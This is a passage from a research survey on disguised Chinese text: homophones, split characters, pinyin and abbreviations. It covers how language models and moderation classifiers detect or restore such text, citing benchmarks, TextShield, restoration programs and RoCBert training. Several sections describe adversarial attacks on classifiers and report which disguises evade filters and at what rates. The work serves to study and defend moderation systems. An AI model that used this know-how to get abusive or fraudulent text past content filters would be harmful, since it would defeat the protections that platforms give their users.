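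Models could often explain what an expression meant but not write the original. Shown a split form of 行吧 ("okay"), DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly explained that the characters had been split, but then gave a paraphrase instead of the original wording. A paraphrase may be enough for a filter that judges meaning, but not for a program that restores the original wording and checks it against a list.

Real posts often mix several kinds of disguise. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,099 examples of a playful online style that combines homophones, split characters, emoji and dialect. Two mild examples are 主包 (zhǔ bāo) for 主播 (zhǔ bō, "streamer") and 彳亍口巴 for 行吧 (xíng ba, "all right").

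The models had to rewrite each text in standard Chinese. Another model marked the results, giving two points for the full meaning and one for part of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 earned 49.4% of the available points, Doubao-Seed-1.8 44.8%, GPT-5.2 44.1% and Qwen3-Max 40.4%. The same four models scored much higher, 75% to 94%, when they chose the right meaning from a list. They correctly judged whether a text was toxic 66% to 75% of the time. Lin and colleagues' results fit the pattern in the slang test, where models recognized more than they could restore.

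The newest models appear in *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, September 2026), which tested six models on 3,001 internet buzzwords, including 398 puns on sound and 136 abbreviations. Each model had to say whether a word, shown on its own, was normally harmful. Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2, are not in SinoGlyphBench.

Only 14% of the words were harmful, so the most useful score is F1 for those words, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that flagged every word would score about 25. With Chinese prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both about 62, Qwen3.7-Max 58.0, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 56.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 48.6. Puns on sound, euphemism, irony and other figures of speech were among the hardest to classify.

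These scores depend on knowledge of slang as well as decoding, and the models saw each word without a sentence for context. GPT-5.5 drafted the reference labels, which people then checked, so its score may be slightly inflated. Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first, as it did with split characters. Wang and colleagues did not alter any sentences, so it remains unknown whether Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max or GLM-5.2 would handle a newly disguised post better than earlier models.

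## Do the generated texts resemble what people write online?

Most of the experiments described so far used text that a program had altered by rule. People who alter their own writing do so for a reason, and that reason affects which words they change and who they expect to understand them.

### Why people write this way

Much of the nonstandard writing online is playful. In the news site Rest of World, the scholar Shaohua Guo describes punning as a long literary tradition that social media has made more popular. One joke, 又双叒叕, repeats 又 ("again") ten times, using characters made of one, two, three and four copies of it. Slang can also show that the writer belongs to a group. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, several primary school teachers have banned expressions such as "yyds" and "xswl" (笑死我了, "I'm dying of laughter") from schoolwork. Some nonstandard writing also saves time,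 since initials are quick to type and a writer in a hurry may leave typos uncorrected.

Spammers and fraudsters have a commercial reason to avoid filters, and people who write abuse want to keep their comments online. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) presents 1,897 disguised Chinese prompts on subjects including fraud and illicit trade.

Others want to discuss subjects that platforms block. Amnesty International's *Pho noodles and pandas* (2020) gives two examples from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, "zf" for 政府 (zhèngfǔ, "government") and "jc" for 警察 (jǐngchá, "police"). In 2022, some people discussing bank protests in Henan province wrote 荷兰 (Hélán, "the Netherlands") instead of 河南 (Hénán), as Qu reported in *Weibo vows to regulate homonyms, 'misspelt' words*. Weibo had just announced a campaign against homophones and misspellings that spread "harmful information".

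In October 2024, China's internet regulator and education ministry began a campaign against irregular language, including homophones and abbreviations. China Digital Times, a site that archives censored posts, collected replies from users who blamed the censors. "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead," one wrote. These comments come from people who objected to the campaign, so they don't show how common it is to write this way to avoid censorship.

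People's motives for rewriting words also overlap. Ye and Zhao (2023), in *I know it's sensitive*, interviewed 22 Weibo users and identified eight ways of rewriting words. Users chose some to avoid detection and others to add meanings, and the rewritten words contributed to slang and memes. An abbreviation that one person uses to get past a filter may be ordinary slang to another, so a filter cannot detect the motive from the spelling.

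### Disguised restaurant reviews

Some customers disguise complaints so that the business, or its translation software, will not understand them. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) collected such reviews from Google Maps. The title refers to 报吃 (bào chī, literally "newspaper eat"), which sounds like 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī, "not tasty") spoken quickly.

Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%). The rate must depend heavily on the setting, since many of the toxic messages in Su and colleagues' sample were disguised. To find more examples, Wan and colleagues searched a larger collection for expressions they already knew, added any new ones to the list and searched again. They found 900 coded reviews this way.

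| Type of disguise | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Homophone that is a real word or phrase | 333 |
| Homophone that is not a real word | 292 |
| Pinyin, initials or other phonetic symbols | 200 |
| Emoji | 48 |
| Whole sentence in cipher | 47 |
| Visual change, such as 口乞 for 吃 ("eat") | 34 |
| Sound borrowed from another language | 7 |

Homophones account for about two thirds of these labels and visual changes for under 4%. The search probably exaggerates the difference, because the list included a dictionary of internet homophones. Still, some tests of language models average over equal numbers of every kind of disguise, which gives character splitting far more weight than it has in these reviews.

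The 900 reviews contain only 184 different coded expressions, so writers often reuse forms that others already know. Searching for known expressions tends to turn up repeats, but the pattern fits how slang spreads. A program that picks a random homophone each time does not produce such conventions.

Because coded reviews are rare, a larger share of flagged reviews would also be false alarms in practice than in tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of recall and precision among the five models tested. It found 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. If those scores cover the whole collection of 7,744 reviews, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, among 10,000 reviews like those in the restaurant sample, it would find about 28 of 35 coded reviews and wrongly flag about 310 others. The number of false alarms might be lower, because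 some of the ordinary reviews in the collection had turned up in the searches and so resembled coded ones.

### Can readers understand machine-made homophones?

In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tested readers on 608 censored Weibo posts after a program had replaced the likely sensitive words with homophones. The program ignored tone and favoured common characters. Three native speakers from a pool of 22 online workers read each post.

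The workers reported difficulty in 52 readings, or 2.9%. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers reported no difficulty. Yet they guessed every original word in only 29.6% of readings, and at least half of the words in 59.8%, even though guessing part of a word counted as correct.

The first result comes from asking people whether they found the post difficult, and someone may follow the general topic without knowing exactly what the writer said. The second is a stricter test of whether a disguise preserves the original wording. The instructions also told workers that homophones had replaced some words, a hint that people reading online don't get. On the other hand, some of the posts concerned old events, including two of the three that confused most readers, which discussed news that was nearly two years old. A writer's followers would know more of the background.

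### Real comments from RedNote

In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) tested models on disguises that people had written themselves. They searched the Chinese social platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu) by hand for comments with words replaced based on their pronunciation, leaving out duplicates, advertisements and comments that might be unclear without context. Three native speakers labelled each comment separately and agreed well (0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, has 250 offensive and 250 harmless comments, sorted by what replaced the original characters.

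| Replacement | Harmless example | Offensive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other characters | 李姐 ("Miss Li") for 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") | 169 | 183 |
| Latin letters | "eye" for 爱 (ài, "love") | 50 | 37 |
| Digits | 88 (bā bā) for 拜拜 (bàibài, "bye-bye") | 13 | 19 |
| A mixture | 1个鸡会 for 一个机会 (yí gè jīhuì, "a chance") | 18 | 11 |

The harmless comments are mostly wordplay and typos, so a model can't do well by treating every odd spelling as abuse.

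Near-homophones account for 370 of the 500 comments and 211 of the 250 offensive ones. Guo and colleagues argue that near-homophones are the main way people evade filters, but they cite the Weibo study, in which a program generated the homophones. Their own data are better evidence, although they selected comments to fit their categories rather than at random. They also argue that programs which match toneless pinyin miss the more inventive near-homophones. Such programs cover differences in tone, but not a changed consonant, as in 荷兰 for 河南.

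The next table shows how many comments each of several models flagged. The standard prompt contained a definition of offensive language and a note that the text might contain homophones. The step-by-step prompt added an instruction to reason before answering. F1 combines the share of offensive comments a model flagged with the share of flagged comments that were offensive.

| Model | Prompt | Offensive comments caught, of 250 | Harmless comments flagged, of 250 | F1 |
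|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 109 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 93 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o | With pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Standard | 131 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Step by step | 101 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | With pinyin | 145 | 39 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Standard | 146 | 38 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Step by step | 118 | 15 | 0.616 |
| QwQ-32B | Own reasoning | 143 | 34 | 0.670 |
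| o3-mini | Own reasoning | 136 | 19 | 0.672 |

The best score, 0.672, is barely higher than the 0.667 a model would get by flagging everything. This comparison understates the models' performance, because o3-mini classified 73% of the comments correctly, whereas flagging everything would get only half right. o3-mini's weakness was missing 114 offensive comments.

These detection rates are close to those for generated homophones. GPT-4o caught 44% of the offensive comments here and 49% of the posts with homophones in the test by Yang and colleagues. The figures for o3-mini were 54% and 49%. The posts, prompts and definitions differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it gives no sign that generated homophones greatly exaggerate the problem. In both tests, models did better on Latin letters than on substitute characters. Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 of 0.832 on letters and 0.528 on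 characters.

The models mostly had higher F1 scores on the dataset's near-homophones than on its exact ones. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of exact homophones. A more likely reason is that 57% of the comments with near-homophones are offensive, compared with 30% of those with exact ones. A model that flagged every comment as offensive would score 0.73 on the first group and 0.46 on the second, so the scores do not show which kind of homophone is harder to read.

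### Why step-by-step prompting made things worse

All five models tested with both prompts had lower F1 scores when asked to reason step by step. In one example, a comment literally means that a building is sheltered from the wind but sounds like an insult about someone's sanity. GPT-4o analysed the literal sentence, looked for offensive homophones, found none and concluded that the comment was harmless.

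Written reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B recover disguised idioms, but Yue and colleagues had deliberately made those strings meaningless and told the models to look for a homophone. The sentence about the building makes sense as it stands, so reasoning about its meaning can reinforce the wrong interpretation. A person can choose a substitute that gives a sentence an innocent meaning, which a random generator does only by accident.

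### Does adding pinyin help?

For the third prompt, Guo and colleagues converted each comment to toneless pinyin and gave the model both the original and the pinyin. GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments than with the standard prompt and wrongly flagged three additional harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more and wrongly flagged two more. The pinyin prompt did not mention homophones, so the gain did not come from a more explicit warning.

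Guo and colleagues write that pinyin recovers much of the lost accuracy. Pinyin more than made up for the accuracy lost through step-by-step prompting, but nobody tested the same comments without disguises, so it is unknown how much the disguises had reduced accuracy. GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments. Pinyin also helps little with digits or English words, because conversion software normally leaves them unchanged.

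Xiao and colleagues had earlier judged the method ineffective. They argued that models recognize pinyin but have trouble with pronunciation, and that the spelling confuses models because pinyin has no direct link to the original phrase. Their results fit this account for the three small models they had fine-tuned. Adding pinyin lowered those models' scores on homophones by 0.02 to 0.03 with Chinese prompts and hardly changed them with English prompts.

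GPT-4o was the exception, with small gains in both languages. It did almost as well with pinyin alone (0.723) as with the altered characters (0.727), so it could read the pinyin. The two studies agree about GPT-4o. On Xiao and colleagues' measure, its gain was about 0.034 in the RedNote test and 0.014 in theirs.

### Errors nobody intended

People also replace characters by accident. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to re-enter the test data for four language tasks by typing and by speaking. Three people typed each sentence, each with different pinyin software. They had to type at least about 40 characters a minute and could not correct mistakes. For the spoken version, ten people from different parts of China read the sentences into their phones in their regional accents, and commercial software transcribed the recordings. About 17% to 19% of the typed characters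 and 13% to 31% of the transcribed ones were wrong.

In a sample of 240 typed sentences, 56% of the errors came from choosing the wrong word from the software's list and 44% from typing the wrong pinyin. One typist entered "yjl" for 要尽力 (yào jìn lì, "must do one's best") and got 药剂量 (yào jì liàng, "drug dosage").

Two judges compared these typed and spoken errors with random homophones in 160 pairs of sentences. They found the typed errors more plausible 87.5% of the time and the spoken ones 86.3%. A random generator might change only the second character of 病毒 (bìngdú, "virus"), giving the non-word 病独, whereas people tend to mistype the whole word.

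The errors still caused large losses. The first three rows of the table are for a Chinese RoBERTa model, and the last row is for a program that writes database queries.

| Task | Original text | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing questions with the same meaning | 78.9% | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| Recognizing questions with different meanings | 65.8% | 81.9% | 87.8% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 69.8% | 60.8% | 56.0% |
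| Turning questions into database queries | 44.9% | 28.9% | 33.4% |

Si and colleagues explain that the model does better in the second row because it relies on shared words to recognize matching questions. Errors leave fewer shared words, so it answers "different" more often without understanding the questions any better. The average of the first two rows falls from 72% to 62% for typing and 58% for speech.

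Si and colleagues also trained the model on random homophones, but this evidently prepared it poorly for the errors people make. On text with typing errors, its accuracy rose 5.6 points for matching question pairs but fell 5.3 points for different ones, so there was almost no overall gain. Its accuracy on questions about a passage fell by about 10 points on unaltered text and 8 on text with typing errors.

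Accidental errors and deliberate disguises can look identical, because both usually preserve some of the sound and pinyin software helps to produce both. But typos can fall anywhere in a sentence, whereas a disguise normally covers the sensitive word. Someone who disguises a word also wants readers to recognize it, while a typist who produces "drug dosage" isn't trying to disguise anything. Nor do accidental errors change in response to a filter. READIN is therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes but only indirect evidence about evasion. Its rules against slow typing and corrections probably produced more errors than usual.

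### What rules exaggerate and what they miss

Random replacement makes disguised text look stranger than it does online. It often replaces words that people have no reason to hide, and it produces homophones that nobody would choose. A model that fails on such text may do better on real messages. A model trained on it may learn to detect the strangeness, which would help less with disguised sentences that read normally.

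Artificial text is still useful for some questions. A model cannot have memorised the nonsense strings that Yue and colleagues generated, so they test whether it can work from sound. Wang and colleagues altered posts under controlled conditions because it is hard to tell in a mixed collection whether a failure comes from the type of change, its position or the choice of posts. Comments from RedNote are more realistic, but they have no unaltered versions for comparison.

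Rule-based programs don't produce many of the disguises people invent. A program that replaces one syllable at a time would not shorten 不好吃 to 报吃, and Argot's list of confusable sounds would not turn 河南 into 荷兰. People also mix methods within a phrase, as in 1个鸡会, or borrow sounds from English. Using a language model instead may not solve this, since *Beyond English and Evasion* argues that model-written examples reflect the model's training and are less inventive than what real users write.

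In a 2014 experiment cited by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues, aliases made up by people were more apt and entertaining than a program's, but an automatic decoder identified them more easily. An alias is also easy to add to a list once it is widely known. Detection is harder before then, when readers can work out a new form from the news or the conversation but a model trained months earlier has had no examples of it.

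## Can the original wording be restored before the model reads it?

A moderation system can try to turn a disguised text back into standard Chinese before classifying it. If r is the restoring program and f the classifier, the system's output for an altered text x′ is f(r(x′)). The classifier often doesn't need to be changed, and a human moderator can see which word the program has substituted. But the program passes its mistakes on to the classifier, including changes to texts that nobody disguised.

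### What spelling correction can repair

Chinese spelling correction is an established field, but its methods usually assume that the input and output have the same length, with one right character for each wrong character in the same position. This suits homophone and look-alike errors, such as 名天 for 明天 ("tomorrow"), because they don't change the number of characters.

Character splitting breaks this rule by turning one character into two. In an example from *CEC-Zero* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 联 is split into 耳 ("ear") and 关 ("close"), so 尽快联系 ("get in touch as soon as possible") becomes 尽快耳关系. A corrector that works position by position can replace 耳 and 关 but cannot merge them. The split also happens to create the everyday word 关系 ("relationship"), which looks correct.

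Full pinyin makes a text even longer. An abbreviation such as "mt" for 明天 has one letter per character, and Feng and Cao designed their decoder around this. But a standard Chinese tokenizer may turn "mt" into a single token, so an ordinary corrector has one position to fill instead of two.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction*, drop the equal-length rule so that their program can also add missing characters and remove extra ones. In its basic form, the score of a candidate correction y for a sentence x is

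log p(y | prompt with x) + log p(y) − D(x, y).

The first term measures how likely a language model is to produce y when asked to correct x, and the second measures how likely y is as a sentence. D is a penalty for the changes, which keeps the program from choosing a more fluent but different sentence. The penalty is 3.75 for replacing a character with one that has the same pinyin, 5.40 for replacing it with a similar-looking one, and 9.00 for deleting it.

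These penalties suit typing errors better than disguises. Correcting 名 to 明 carries a penalty of 3.75, so the product of the two probabilities must rise by a factor of about 43 (e³·⁷⁵). Turning 日月 into 明 takes a replacement and a deletion. Even if the program treats 日 and 明 as similar in shape, the penalty is 14.40, and the product must rise by a factor of about 1.8 million. In a sentence about meeting tomorrow, 日月天 is so odd that correcting it to 明天 ("tomorrow") might still produce that large a rise, but a program for disguised text would need a smaller penalty for joining parts.

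A 7-billion-parameter model using the method scored an F1 of 56.0 on a test set of wrong, missing and extra characters. DeepSeek-V3, which is almost a hundred times larger, scored 54.6 when prompted with examples. However, those errors were accidental, and people who disguise a message may change several characters in one sentence. According to Sheng (2024), spelling correctors still struggle with sentences that contain several errors, and they tend to change correct text.

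### TextShield: restoration as translation

Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, treated disguised Chinese as a language to translate into standard Chinese. Their example is a warning to keep away from gambling, 洁身自好远离堵搏, in which the look-alikes 堵搏 stand for 赌博 ("gambling"). The system has three steps:

1. A translation model reads the altered text x′ and searches for the most probable clean text. It writes one character at a time, so the output can differ in length from the input.
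2. The classifier gives each character of the result three embeddings. One comes from the characters it usually occurs with, one from a picture of 24 by 24 pixels, and one from its pinyin.
3. The classifier combines the three embeddings and chooses a label.

The probability that the translation model assigns to a clean text x₁ … xₙ is the product

p(x₁ | x′) × p(x₂ | x₁, x′) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, x′).

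Li and colleagues built the system for two tasks, detecting abusive posts and detecting pornographic posts. For each task, they collected 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless posts of about 40 characters from Weibo, the shopping site Taobao and other sources. They trained the translation model on two million pairs of altered and clean texts per task, half made from film comments and half from the posts.

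To test the defence, the researchers adapted the English attack program TextBugger to Chinese. The adapted version could insert meaningless symbols, split characters, or replace them with pinyin, traditional forms, look-alikes or homophones. Over 98% of a sample of real disguised posts fitted one of these six types.

The table gives results for a CNN that detects abuse. The middle column covers real disguised posts with up to three changes. In the last column, the attacker could query the whole system, including its defence, and make up to four changes per text.

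| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary posts | Real disguised abuse detected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.0% | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector, an open spelling corrector | 84% | 50.6% | 83.0% |
| Commercial spelling corrector | 85% | 48.5% | 78.6% |
| Shape and sound embeddings only | 87% | 73.2% | 62.2% |
| Translation only | 87% | 86.9% | 37.5% |
| Translation and embeddings | 88% | 92.0% | 21.9% |

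The spelling correctors hardly helped with disguised posts and made the classifier less accurate on ordinary ones, because they wrongly treated some toxic words as misspellings. Translation contributed more than the embeddings, but the combination worked best. Texts made to fool the undefended CNN succeeded against the full system 8.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for texts made with access to the full system. The attack used about 60 queries per successful text, so a longer search, such as the immune-based one with thousands of queries, might succeed more often.

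Real posts were harder to restore than generated ones. Translation reduced the share of wrong words in generated abusive texts from 19.8% to 5.1%, a drop of about three quarters. The share fell from 29.2% to 12.2% in real abusive posts, a drop of 58%, and from 33.7% to 19.7% in real pornographic posts, a drop of 42%.

The translation model was particularly weak at correcting homophones. In the real posts, it corrected over 60% of inserted symbols, but fewer than 20% of the homophones in abusive posts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. Li and colleagues argue that the detection rate was high because the classifier often needs only one or two of the changes corrected. The sound embeddings may also help the classifier with homophones that remain.

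All 2,000 real disguised posts in each task were harmful, so the test cannot measure how often the system would flag harmless posts written with homophones or pinyin. TextShield's translation step needs no retraining of the classifier, as Li and colleagues say of the whole defence, but the network that processes character shapes has to be trained together with the classifier.

Under the same attack, four commercial moderation services failed 81% to 94% of the time. This comparison favours TextShield, because Li and colleagues trained it on posts from the same collection as the test texts. In 2020, they were adding it to Alibaba's moderation service but reported no results from that use. The real posts they collected are therefore the closest evidence of how it would perform in practice.

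### Homophones and a list of abusive terms

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, restore homophones without training a model. Their program needs a list of abusive terms and a graph that links characters with similar sounds. It ignores tone, accepts any reading of a character, and links the same easily confused sounds as Argot, plus n and l. It then works as follows:

1. Compare every short string in the text with every listed term of the same length.
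2. Mark the string as a possible disguise if each of its characters is linked to the matching character of the term.
3. For each possible disguise, use a language model to compare the probability of the sentence X with that of X′, the same sentence with the listed term put in.
4. Make the replacement that raises the probability most, then recalculate the others. Stop when no replacement makes the sentence more probable.

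The test for a replacement is whether

log P(X) − log P(X′) < 0.

Comparing whole sentences lets the program use the words on both sides of a disguised term, even though the language model reads from left to right. Replacing one term at a time also helps, because each restored word gives better context for the next.

The researchers tested the program on 4,586 posts from Xiao and colleagues' collection and 10,415 from COLDataset. The scores are F1 for whole sentences, where a sentence counts as correct only if a program restored every disguised character and changed nothing else.

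| Method | Xiao and colleagues' posts | COLDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every possible disguise | 2.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Simple-CSC, a spelling corrector | 41.3 | 57.4 |
| Graph and list, checked by BERT | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| Graph and list, checked by a 7-billion-parameter model | 70.0 | 88.5 |

The gains are large, but the test suits the method unusually well. A program created the disguises by replacing listed terms with homophones, so the correct term was always on the list. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not have this list, and their prompt asked them only to correct disguised wrong characters. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot discover new abusive terms. They also did not test whether restoring the posts made a classifier more accurate.

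The list probably needs more upkeep than the graph. Replacing the graph with one covering 20,992 characters lowered the score on the first collection only from 70.0 to 68.4. The method also worked when links between look-alike characters replaced the homophone links, but it doesn't handle split characters or emoji.

### How a list can pull in innocent text

A short list of terms can match many harmless strings by sound. Each syllable has about eight common characters if tone is ignored, so a two-character term sounds like roughly 8 × 8 = 64 strings. A list of 387 such terms, the size Ma and colleagues used for the first collection, would match nearly 25,000 strings. Most of these are meaningless, but some are everyday words.

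The program matches 干净 (gānjìng, "clean"), for example, to gàngjīng, a slang word for someone who argues for the sake of it. In the constructed sentence 房间很干净 ("The room is very clean"), the slang word makes no sense, so the language model should reject it. In 这个人很干净 ("This person is very clean"), the slang word would be less out of place, so the model has less evidence against it. An insult elsewhere in the sentence might make the model even more likely to accept the slang word.

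Without the language model's check, the program needlessly changed 18.7% of all characters in the first collection, and only 9.7% of its changes were correct. The check reduced needless changes to 0.18% of characters and raised the share of correct changes to 90.4%, but it also lowered the share of disguised characters that the program restored from 77.8% to 64.1%.

The program can only replace an unlisted string with a listed term, so its remaining mistakes make innocent text look abusive, never the reverse. A general spelling corrector can also make abusive text look innocent, as when those tested with TextShield "corrected" toxic words.

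Some wrong replacements are harmless. In a post about emotional neglect, 女生 (nǚshēng, "girls") appeared as 女省. The program restored it as 女性 (nǚxìng, "women"), because 省 can also be read xǐng. Both words were evidently on the second list, the search terms used to collect the posts. Such a list includes neutral words for groups of people, so finding one of its terms in a restored text does not prove abuse.

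Three readers judged 89% of 200 restored posts to be free of disguises, compared with 77% for Simple-CSC. They checked for remaining disguises, so the figure doesn't measure how often the program damaged wording that wasn't disguised. Ma and colleagues consider human review essential if anyone uses the method for moderation.

### Can language models restore splits and abbreviations?

In *MTCSC*, Liang and Zhou (2025) define correcting split characters as a separate task. It requires finding a run of characters that came from one character and merging them, so the output can be shorter than the input. They tested three language models on news and social media sentences in which a program had split characters. They told the models in the prompt that the text might contain split characters.

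The full method adds two steps. If the output is longer than the input, the program gives the model both lengths and prompts it to try again. The program also searches a collection of correct sentences for similar ones and shows them to the model. The scores are F1, and a correction counted only if it matched the original sentence exactly.

| Model | News: prompt only | News: full method | Social media: prompt only | Social media: full method |
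|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.6 | 26.2 | 5.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-plus | 34.3 | 47.2 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.2 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 |

For DeepSeek-V3, checking the length added less than one point on either set, while retrieving similar sentences added nearly nine on news and three on social media. Liang and Zhou built the collection partly from the training data for the same task and credit the gain to retrieved sentences that contain the merged characters. Text on a new topic or with new slang would probably benefit less.

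A small model trained on the right kinds of changes can restore the original wording much better than a large model given only a prompt. *Learning from Mistakes* presents LIMIT, a program that rewrites a sentence instead of filling fixed positions. During training, it also generates several corrections, ranks them by how close they are to the original, and learns to avoid the worse ones. Each test had 1,000 sentences, about half of them altered.

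| Corrector | F1: full pinyin | F1: abbreviation | F1: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with ten examples | 22.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| LIMIT | 84.6 | 63.5 | 93.2 |

LIMIT found splits the easiest to restore and abbreviations the hardest, as expected, since splits preserve the most of the original character and abbreviations the least. It left 310 errors uncorrected in the abbreviation test but only 67 in the splitting test. Little can be inferred about current models from GPT-3.5's scores.

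Lin and colleagues obtained a similar gain by training large language models on their own corrections. Their program alters clean sentences by splitting characters, swapping homophones and making other changes, then has the model propose four corrections. The reward for each proposal is

R = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂,

where r₁ measures how close its meaning is to the clean sentence, r₂ how close it is to the largest group of similar proposals, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. No person has to label any errors.

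On messages to customer service, training raised the F1 score of Qwen3-32B from 77.4 to 95.3 for splits and from 90.8 to 96.4 for homophones. Without such training, GPT-4 scored 75.3 on splits and Claude 3.7 scored 74.1. Only 3% of the roughly 2,100 messages, about 63, contained splits, so a single message can move the splitting score by more than a point. Lin and colleagues did not report results for abbreviations, and they expect new kinds of error to require additions to the changes used in training.

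Much of the research on correction still doesn't cover deliberately disguised text. *CSRP* (2026) trains a language model to reason before it corrects a sentence, using about 269,000 examples. The data the paper lists cover spelling and grammar errors but include no separate sets for split characters or abbreviations.

### When a correction changes the meaning

A program that merges split characters can also merge characters that belong apart. For example, the constructed sentence 这是一场女子篮球比赛 means "This is a women's basketball match." But 女 and 子 are also the parts of 好 ("good"), which the chain-based attack split into 女子. A program that merges them produces 这是一场好篮球比赛, "This is a good basketball match."

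The new sentence is fluent and shorter, so it would pass both a fluency check and Liang and Zhou's length check. But it omits the fact that women are playing, and a sentiment classifier might now label a neutral statement as positive. Only the wider context, such as the name of a women's team, could show that the original was right. A classifier given both versions could still use the original wording.

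Language models can also change wording that has nothing to do with the error. In an example from Liang and Zhou, DeepSeek-V3 corrected a wrong character in a place name in a literary description of a landscape, but also changed 真是风景这边独好 ("the scenery here really is finest of all") to 风景独特 ("the scenery is distinctive"). When they supplied similar sentences, the model left the phrase alone. In *C-LLM* (2024), a model that should have corrected 详析 to 详细 ("detailed") instead replaced 析 with 实 ("accurate"), which does not sound like it. *C-LLM* attributes such errors to tokens that cover several characters, and trains a model to work one character at a time.

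LIMIT made 24 to 43 needless changes per 1,000 sentences in the tests of splitting, abbreviation and full pinyin. If one post in a hundred were disguised, a similar rate would mean two to four needless changes for every disguised post. The program would also have to process every post, because the disguised ones cannot be identified in advance. Lin and colleagues' larger model generated 92 tokens a second on one processor when handling one text at a time, enough for two or three short posts.

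Better restoration may also do little to help the classifier. *Learning from Mistakes* placed LIMIT in front of a BERT model that detects offensive posts. The model's accuracy was 93.1% on the original posts and 80.5% on altered ones. Restoration raised accuracy on the altered posts only to 82.4%, recovering about a seventh of the loss. On app descriptions, accuracy after restoration was 59.7%, higher than the 58.4% on the original texts, so LIMIT must have done something other than recover the original wording. In all five tasks, the scores on unaltered text are identical with and without LIMIT. Since LIMIT is known to make needless changes, those scores probably come from texts that never passed through it. If so, its effect on accuracy for ordinary posts was not measured.

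## Can models be trained to read changed text?

A restoring program can damage a text before it reaches the classifier. Researchers have therefore also tried to make classifiers read disguised text directly, mainly by giving them the sound and shape of each character as extra input and by training them on altered sentences.

### Sound and shape as extra input

*ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a BERT-style model three embeddings for each character. The first is the usual character embedding. The second comes from pictures of the character in three fonts, each 24 by 24 pixels. The third comes from its pinyin. For 猫 (māo, "cat"), the program passes the sequence m, a, o and a tone symbol to a small network that processes neighbouring pairs of symbols.

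If each embedding is a list of D numbers, joining the three gives 3D numbers. A learned matrix W reduces them to D again:

e = W[c; g; p],

where c stands for the character, g for its shape and p for its sound. From that point on, the model works like an ordinary BERT.

When 名 replaces 明 in 明天 ("tomorrow"), c and g change but p stays the same, since both characters are pronounced míng. The model still receives the right sound but need not use it. Sun and colleagues trained it on about four billion characters of ordinary web text, where the character almost always gives the right meaning, so training did little to teach it to rely on the sound when the two conflict. They aimed to improve its understanding of normal text, including characters such as 乐, which means "music" when read yuè and "happy" when read lè.

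Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) call ChineseBERT's gain in robustness "very limited" in *RoChBert*, but that fits only some of their results. They attacked several models with a Chinese version of TextBugger that could change up to 20% of the characters. The attack succeeded on 59% of film reviews against ChineseBERT and 60% against BERT, and the gap was just as small for sentence pairs. The gap was larger on news, at 36% against ChineseBERT and 43% against BERT, and larger still on hotel and product reviews, at 43% against ChineseBERT and 69% against BERT.

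### How RoCBert samples altered sentences

RoCBert also takes characters' sound and shape as input, but Su and colleagues trained it on pairs of an ordinary sentence and an altered version. The program that alters the sentences randomly chooses how many characters to change, which ones, and how.

For a sentence of n characters, it draws a number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.15n and a standard deviation of 1, then rounds it to a whole number. It always changes at least one character. A 20-character sentence has a mean of 3, which gives these probabilities:

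| Characters changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |

The 15% average is the highest rate that Su and colleagues had found harmless to human readers. It also worked best for training when they compared rates between 5% and 25%.

To choose the characters, the program deletes each word in turn and measures how much this raises the loss of a language model, meaning how much harder the sentence becomes to predict. If deleting the word w raises the loss by L(w), and w has |w| characters, the program picks each of them with probability

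e^L(w) / (|w| × Σ e^L(v)),

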